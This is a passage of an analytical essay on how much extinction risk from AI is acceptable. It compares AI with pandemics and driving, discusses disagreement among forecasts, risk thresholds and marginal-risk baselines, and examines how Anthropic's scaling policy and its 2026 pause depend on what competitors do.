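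Russell adds that we shouldn't board his plane unless we are certain that everyone has done their job. Taken literally, this means accepting no risk whatever the benefits, which violates the continuity axiom. He doesn't seem to mean this literally, since he would accept a chance of 1 in 100 million. His point that the flight never ends is stronger, because even a small yearly risk of extinction adds up if it continues forever.

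A better version of the charge uses the same-feature test. Suppose a biologist proposes an experiment with a 10% chance of releasing a virus that kills everyone and a 90% chance of curing old age. An AI developer who says that the benefits of AI justify imposing a 10% risk of extinction on people who haven't agreed to it should, to be consistent, let the biologist go ahead. I suspect most such developers would try to stop her.

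If so, the size of the benefits can't be their whole reason. The other reason usually given is that somebody else will build AI if they don't, and Smith thinks this matters more to the companies than immortality does. This reason passes the test only if they would also approve of the biologist's experiment when a more careless laboratory was about to do it anyway.

### Viruses, wars and cars

People who worry about AI face a charge of inconsistency if they protest about it but not about hazards that are just as bad. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz quote James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis and says that we tolerate the risks we are used to and fear new ones. His example is people who think flying is more dangerous than driving. Broad and Metz also quote the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who considers an escaped virus a much greater worry than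 an escaped AI.

This charge concerns how much effort people will spend to reduce equal dangers, which is an exchange rate, not a ceiling on acceptable risk. It also assumes that people who fear AI are relaxed about everything else, which is doubtful. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists pandemic scientists and nuclear scientists among the supporters. But signing a statement takes almost no effort, so it doesn't show how the signatories divide their time or money.

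They may also think the hazards are not equally bad. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That averages at least 10,000 in a million a year, a hundred times the risk that driving adds for the commuter. The commuter also chooses to drive, and driving gets her a better job. Someone who shares his estimate can worry more about AI than about cars without being inconsistent.

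Pandemics are a fairer comparison, since nobody chooses them or benefits from them. Broad and Metz cite the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic within a century as evidence that experts think the threat is low. But that comes to about 340 in a million a year, more than three times the commuter's risk from driving. A person who accepts Ord's figure should want substantial effort to go into preventing pandemics. Whether she should put her own effort there depends on how much it would achieve, and a protest might do more to change the plans of a few AI companies than to stop a virus.

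Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, make a stronger criticism of the 2023 signatories. If the industry leaders among them believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres. Failing to do so would be incoherent in the way described in the first section, where someone intends an end but not the means she believes necessary. Lazar and colleagues think it more likely that most signatories expected the danger to be some way off. That explanation was reasonable in 2023, but it is harder to apply to a senior researcher who puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. He needs some other reason for staying, such as a belief that his company's departure wouldn't help.

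Hammitt's observation still applies to some people. Someone who fears a new hazard more than an old one that is alike in probability, harm, benefits and consent has to say that novelty itself matters to her, and then show the same dislike of other new things. She might instead reasonably argue that a new hazard has no accident record, so its probability could be higher than anyone thinks, but that argument concerns probability rather than her tolerance for risk.

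### Disagreement about the odds

Forecasts of extinction from AI vary widely. The Irish Times cites a study in which 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance at 0.38% by the end of the century. That is about 50 in a million a year, which is half the commuter's risk from driving and 1/200 of the estimate by Anthropic's head of alignment science. Two people who would accept the same risks could therefore easily take opposite sides in the debate.

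A developer who goes ahead while believing the risk is 2% shows only that the most risk he would accept is at least 2%. If a critic wants him to stop because she believes the risk is 10%, her limit is below 10%. They could both have a limit of 5%. Amodei, who puts the risk at 25% and goes ahead, does disagree with this critic, though possibly about what would happen if he stopped rather than how much risk is tolerable.

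Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and half put it at 10% or more. If they all shared a ceiling of 5% on acceptable risk, at least a quarter would want to go ahead and at least half would want to stop. For anyone with a much lower ceiling, these differences hardly matter. One commenter on the article says the policy should be much the same whether the risk is 2% or 17%, which is to lower it by a few orders of magnitude.

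The numbers often describe different events. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2023 gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. The periods also vary. Shendruk quotes the Anthropic researcher's figure as a risk over the next decade and then describes it as a risk by 2030, which would more than double the risk per year.

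A single figure also leaves out how the person giving it expects people to respond to the danger. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that one person may give a high probability because she thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and another because she thinks people could prevent it but won't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. This is plausible, but it makes his position harder to defend in one respect. If more care would lower the 25%, then getting AI's benefits doesn't require accepting a 25% risk, and going ahead at that level would be like using the old anaesthetic when a safer one is available.

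Véliz thinks that such scattered predictions tell us little about the world, and Shendruk complains that no data support them. They may be right, but a government without a good estimate still has to decide whether to let companies continue, and ignorance doesn't justify acting as though the risk were zero. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* usefully points out that an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability. It also warns that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable once extinction enters the calculation. Expected utility theory doesn't imply this, because the share of utility worth giving up to avoid extinction shrinks in proportion to its probability.

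### Thresholds for AI

In an interview with NDTV, Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contains an early proposal for how to do this. A risk threshold caps the probability of a given harm. A capability threshold concerns what an AI system can do, such as help a novice make a weapon, and a compute threshold concerns how much computation went into training it.

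At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, but they could choose which kind to use. Companies have mostly preferred capability thresholds, which are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues object that nobody knows whether capability thresholds keep the risk acceptably low. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds.

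Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. A company decides that its model may raise the yearly chance of a success by at most 1 in 10,000. Each person's chance may therefore rise by at most 1 in a million, so the company should add safeguards if tests show that the model improves a novice's chances by more than 10%. If 1,000 people are trying, the limit falls to 1%. The company probably has little idea how many people are trying, which is why Koessler and colleagues don't want risk estimates to settle decisions by themselves.

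Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing a limit in advance would prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but they warn that companies would then have an incentive to produce low risk estimates instead. The argument that thresholds help to allocate safety resources consistently is less convincing. In the example of the trains and buses, setting an equal limit for both wasted lives. Thresholds for several kinds of harm will likewise allocate money well only if someone has compared the cost of meeting them. Koessler and colleagues do say that whoever sets a threshold must weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of precautions should count, and allow for uncertainty about all of these. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set thresholds.

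### Marginal risk

The company in that example limits how much its model adds to an existing danger. This added danger is the model's marginal risk, and its size depends on the baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI, what people can find on the internet, or the best model a competitor already sells.

Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and each new model adds 0.009. If companies measure from the best model already on sale, they can release ten models in turn without breaking the limit, and the risk will have risen by 0.09 points, nine times the limit. If they measure from a world without AI, the second model would break the limit. Two companies that announce the same limit may therefore have very different risk tolerances.

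The choice of baseline should depend on whether the new danger replaces an old one, as surgery does for a patient, or adds to it, as driving does. If criminals can already get the same help from another model, withholding the new model protects nobody. But if the new model gives them a second, different way to succeed, its risk adds to the existing model's, however dangerous the existing model is.

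Established risk management partly guards against convenient baselines by having organizations set their criteria for acceptable risk before they evaluate the risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) follow this order in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and warn that emerging safety practices for advanced AI often fit poorly with established frameworks or may undermine them. A baseline that rises whenever a competitor releases something is hard to reconcile with criteria fixed in advance.

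### Anthropic and its competitors

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a company's risk tolerance can depend on what others do. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the version of 24 February 2026 changed this mainly because of a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every leading developer, and if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. The new policy ties pausing to the company's lead over its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world at large.

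A company can coherently accept a much higher risk from AI than from nuclear reactors. Suppose Anthropic believes that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if it stays in the race and 30% if it leaves. Staying would then lower everyone's risk by five percentage points, which could justify it even if AI had no benefits, and a fixed promise to pause would oblige the company to make the world more dangerous. Anthropic could still support a limit of 1 in 10 million for reactors, because closing a reactor doesn't cause somebody else to open a worse one.

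The whole argument depends on the 30% figure, which Anthropic's own behaviour may affect. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself. If its departure would lead the others to slow down, so that the risk fell to 20%, staying would raise the risk from 20% to 25%. A company with a great deal of money at stake is also a poor judge of whether its rivals are less careful than it is. Its rivals presumably think Anthropic is less careful than they are, so at least some of these companies must be wrong.

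A table with invented figures shows what one company might believe about the chance of catastrophe.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 25% | 15% |
| Company stops | 30% | 1% |

The company lowers the risk by matching its rival, whether the rival races or stops. Gilman calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side would keep racing even if the other stopped. He also reports Russell's remark that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said this year that they would stop if everyone else did. If they mean it, and the rival's table looks the same, they lack assurance that the others would stop too. Commercial pressure could turn this back into a prisoner's dilemma. Russell told Fortune (2026) that the chief executives want to disarm but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake them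 and investors would throw them out.

Pausing only when ahead addresses a company's fear of falling behind, but it is a poor way to end a race. If two companies are level and each follows this rule, neither pauses, although both would much prefer a 1% risk to a 25% risk. A promise to stop when the others verifiably stop would fit the figures in the table better. The case for Anthropic's approach is therefore stronger if the company also works for rules that bind everyone, and its policy does include recommendations for the whole industry.

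Anthropic has revised the policy since February. Anthropic says version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even when the policy doesn't require it. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors.

On 30 November 2026 the company used that freedom. It paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI for research on later models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the six-week delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue, and that he may extend the delay if safety work hasn't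 progressed enough by January.

The delay suggests a company can hold back on its own, at least briefly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. But six weeks is short, and one day's share price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a two-year pause. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, rather than a halt.

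Amodei now says that only legislation can ensure that all companies comply. One would expect this if his tolerance for risk really depends on his competitors. If a law held every developer to the same safety standard and Anthropic still wanted to run a 25% risk, it could no longer give competition as the reason.
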